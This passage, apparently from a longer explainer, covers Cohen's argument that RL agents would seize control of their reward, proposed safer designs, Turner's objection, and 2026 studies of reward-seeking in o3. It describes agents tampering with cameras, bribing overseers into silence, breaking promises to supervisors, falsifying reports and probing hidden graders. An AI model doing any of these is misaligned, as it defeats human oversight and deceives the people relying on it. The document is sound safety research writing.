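A designer could block the argument by building an agent for which at least one of the six assumptions fails. Cohen told Hear This Idea that designing such agents was the most promising way to find new ideas in AI safety.

### Designs that break an assumption

One change is to make the agent myopic, so that it counts only near-term rewards. A test is then no longer worthwhile, and assumption 4 fails. Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its next hour, but longer horizons made him nervous. The agent's hour ends when a clock sends a signal, and an agent that could break the clock might prolong the hour indefinitely. A safe horizon therefore has to be too short for the agent to break the clock, which is much easier than taking over the world.

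Cohen had also designed a setup meant to make taking control impossible, so that assumption 5 fails. A myopic agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it questions and gives it rewards. The agent can only put text on a screen, and the session ends early if a detector finds that information might leak out. The agent counts only the rewards it gets before the operator leaves, so it gains nothing from a scheme that would bring rewards only afterwards. In the classic thought experiment about a boxed AI, by contrast, the agent can talk to someone outside the box, and Cohen accepted that a sufficiently advanced agent could use that person to gain power.

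The short horizon doesn't stop the agent from learning from all its earlier sessions, though it pursues reward only in the current one. It might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen thought this "bad, but not a disaster", because developers could keep adjusting the system without risking extinction. Under this design, the agent can help the world only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

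A pessimistic agent can keep a long horizon, but it plans differently from the agent in assumption 2. It considers every world-model that still fits its past observations reasonably well, and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it:

chosen plan = the plan with the highest min<sub>m</sub> V<sub>m</sub>(plan)

V<sub>m</sub>(plan) is the reward that model m predicts for a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model predicts a reward of 1 if the agent covers the camera, while another predicts a reward of 0 because people will switch the agent off. Both predict 0.6 if it carries on as usual. An ordinary agent that gives the first model a probability of 90% and the second 10% expects a reward of 0.9 from covering the camera, so it covers it. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0 for covering the camera and 0.6 for carrying on, so it carries on.

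At first such an agent would find almost everything too risky, so it would ask a human mentor to act whenever all its options looked bad, and learn from the results which actions are harmless. Cohen said it would eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor, and he expected it to do better. Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes had built RAMBO, a practical system based on a similar principle, which sets two neural networks against each other. One chooses actions to raise the expected reward, and the other adjusts the model of the world to lower it, as far as past data allow. Cohen thought a much larger version might plausibly be both safe and superhuman. His own attempt to make pessimistic RL work in practice was stuck when he gave the interview.

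Cohen hoped that developers would avoid all these designs and keep to imitation learning, in which a program predicts what a person would do and then does it. Such a program does not maximise a reward. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making "a pretty egregious error" about human behaviour. Cohen acknowledged that some safety researchers disagree with him about this. Imitation also has a commercial drawback, because it gives developers no clear way to build a program that surpasses the people it imitates.

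Quantilization, an idea Cohen credited to Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. The agent imitates a person, but only the best-scoring part of what that person might do, such as the top 10%. Cohen thought that if the imitation were exact, even the top trillionth would probably be safe, because the agent would still do only things a human might do.

His worry was that real imitation is inexact. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor leaves some probability for actions that it can't rule out. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to a plan that no human would follow, and that this plan brings the highest reward. The plan then has far more probability than it needs to fill the top trillionth:

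10<sup>−6</sup> / 10<sup>−12</sup> = 1,000,000

The quantilizer would choose the plan every time, as a reward maximiser would. Cohen suggested an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, another possible way out, in which the agent receives no reward but infers people's goals from their actions and pursues those goals. The agent has to observe those actions through some machine, so its records fit both a distal model, in which people acted to do good and avoid harm, and a proximal model, in which they acted to have human-like actions entered into the machine. An agent that adopted the proximal model would seize the machine and keep entering such actions. Cohen allowed that the agent might find this model less believable from the start than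 an RL agent would find its own proximal model.

One interviewer proposed attacking assumption 3 by putting slips of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which fits the data just as well. That model is slightly more complicated, though, and Cohen was interested in whether many such complications could make an agent disregard it.

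### Does training make an agent want reward?

Some researchers doubt that RL will usually produce agents that aim at reward. In July 2022, a month before the paper appeared, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought and need not become what the agent wants.

Suppose a person rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about trash, cans and movements. Later the agent learns that the button produces reward. According to Turner, it still has no reason to seize the button, because nothing has trained it to act for the sake of reward. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, so less trash would end up in the can.

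A natural reply is that training selects the agents that get the most reward, so it should favour agents that aim at reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it. Selection for reward also favours anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the agent does equally well whether it seeks reward, the goal or red objects.

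Turner made an exception for Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, which "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" under almost any reward function, but considered it irrelevant to real systems. In September 2023, he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, without using a model of the world to plan. The agents in the 2022 paper do plan with world-models, so they fall outside the essay's stated scope. The objection still matters for forecasting, because developers have trained many language models with policy gradient methods.

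Cohen replied on Hear This Idea by setting aside the word "reward" and returning to the agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. A chatbot might learn to seek the words "perfect, that's great" from its user, and could get them by tampering with the microphone. Cohen also doubted that an agent could collect reward far better than any person "without trying".

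This shows that a flexible agent needs evidence about its goal, but an agent can use evidence without wanting it. A person who reads a thermometer to learn whether a room is warm doesn't usually want to heat the thermometer. In the paper's terms, that person believes the distal model. Cohen's conclusion that an agent would end up wanting the reading itself still requires the agent to take the proximal model seriously and find a test that requires little sacrifice.

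Part of the dispute is only about words. Cohen would say a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win, and he regards these as the same claim. The substantive disagreement is about how often training will produce agents like that outside narrow settings such as chess. Cohen thinks producing them would take an enormous built-in bias, which would make the agent worse at other things. Turner expects an agent to become attached to something that came with reward in the past, such as tidy rooms, before it understands where reward comes from.

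Experiments on goal misgeneralization bear on this disagreement. In them, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. An agent that has always found a star on the right of the screen may go right even when the star is on the left. Cohen said that a rational agent would try one guess, look at the reward and correct itself, but that in some of these experiments the agent may no longer see any reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They began by observing that nobody had a principled way to predict which goals such agents would pursue. If they are right, Turner and Cohen cannot settle the matter by argument alone.

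Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that hasn't finished optimising us. People do fairly well at passing on their genes, but not amazingly well. Evolution also responds only to what has actually happened, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. An RL system with a model of the world could train on imagined cases, including a world with sperm banks, and correct its behaviour in advance. Turner is right that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. But Cohen claims that better training would bring the agent's aims closer to what was selected for, and human evolution is weak evidence about that.

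### Would several agents keep one another in check?

One objection is that if many advanced agents existed, perhaps none of them could take control. Cohen expected equally strong agents to cooperate and leave people out. He used the same reasoning against having moderately advanced agents oversee a much more advanced one. The stronger agent could offer to secure maximal reward for its overseers forever if they kept quiet, and they would have no reason to refuse. More layers of overseers wouldn't help, since each could accept the same offer.

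An interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen thought this would be unstable, like two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide above the basket every time. Eventually one agent would slip. For instance, if both agents act mainly by persuading people, the one that loses people's trust loses most of its power.

The reply works only if overseers care about the distant future and believe the offer. An overseer that cares only about today's reward, and gets it for reporting misconduct, would do better to report. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a related argument in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that separate copies of a reward-seeking AI generally share no goal, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. Many such systems would also take little to satisfy. Redwood still expects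 wildly superhuman ones to pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

### Evidence from language models

By 2026, researchers could test parts of this dispute on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further with RL, using a program called a grader to score the model's answers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two behaviours that people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will get high reward and acting on that reasoning. The boat-racing program that collected bonus items hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably detect it is seeking reward, even though it behaves well.

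This makes reward-seeking hard to see, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user often do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure is the difference between the copies:

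grader gap = rate of behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
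|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions OpenAI's leadership took the opposite side from the grader, so when the late version followed the grader, as it mostly did, it went against its developer. It had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. Coming to believe that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

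Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They made 36 altered copies of each of four versions of o3 and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap grew during RL whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, while the gaps between those rivals changed much less. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. The researchers tested two other explanations, that later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found that neither accounted for the change.

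The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits were known. Redwood Research had trained two models to hack their rewards. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b against 33 for the unmodified version, and 15 against 2 for Kimi K2.5. The method was less reliable on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

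In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the o3 result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seeking.

The o3 findings support assumption 1, that capable agents form hypotheses about where reward comes from, and count against any broad claim that RL does not make models seek reward. They also give some support to assumption 3, because a model that follows the grader when its developer wants something else is not treating the grader as irrelevant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number.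 A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Assumption 2 is that an agent will seek information when it is worth having. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 opened or searched for the grading program in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

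Other researchers are trying to explain when reward-seeking spreads. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during RL, and test it on several models and training set-ups. They want to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

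*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training contains 100 equally common kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them can earn reward in 1% of attempts, whereas working out what the grader wants can help in all of them. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Turner acknowledged a similar possibility in 2022, writing that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more widely than any task-specific skill.

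These models follow a grader's preferences, whereas the agent in the 2022 paper takes control of the grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer, using four games with loopholes, one of which allows reward tampering. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, but the experimenters had put them there deliberately.

The time horizon also differs. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, meaning the task it is working on. That makes it myopic in Cohen's sense, and assumption 4 fails for a sufficiently myopic agent. None of these experiments tests whether an agent could overpower people who resisted it, as assumptions 5 and 6 require, or whether doing so would lead to extinction.

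### The policy proposals

Cohen and Hutter suggested a possible ban on long-term planning agents in The Conversation, which follows from the same reasoning about time horizons. Under such a ban, developers could still build myopic agents and programs that only imitate people. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues wrote more firmly in Science in 2024, proposing to forbid sufficiently capable long-term planners.

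Such rules would have to distinguish long-term planning from ordinary work on a long task. This may be difficult when an agent's horizon depends on how its developers trained it. An agent that broke its clock would also have a longer horizon than its developers had declared.

Cohen and Hutter also advised armed forces that neither they nor their adversaries could successfully use an agent of this kind as a weapon, because a weapon has to be directable as well as destructive. They hoped that few enough organisations were trying to build very advanced RL agents that someone might persuade them to choose safer directions. Four years later, Højmark and colleagues wrote that every leading AI lab was scaling up RL.
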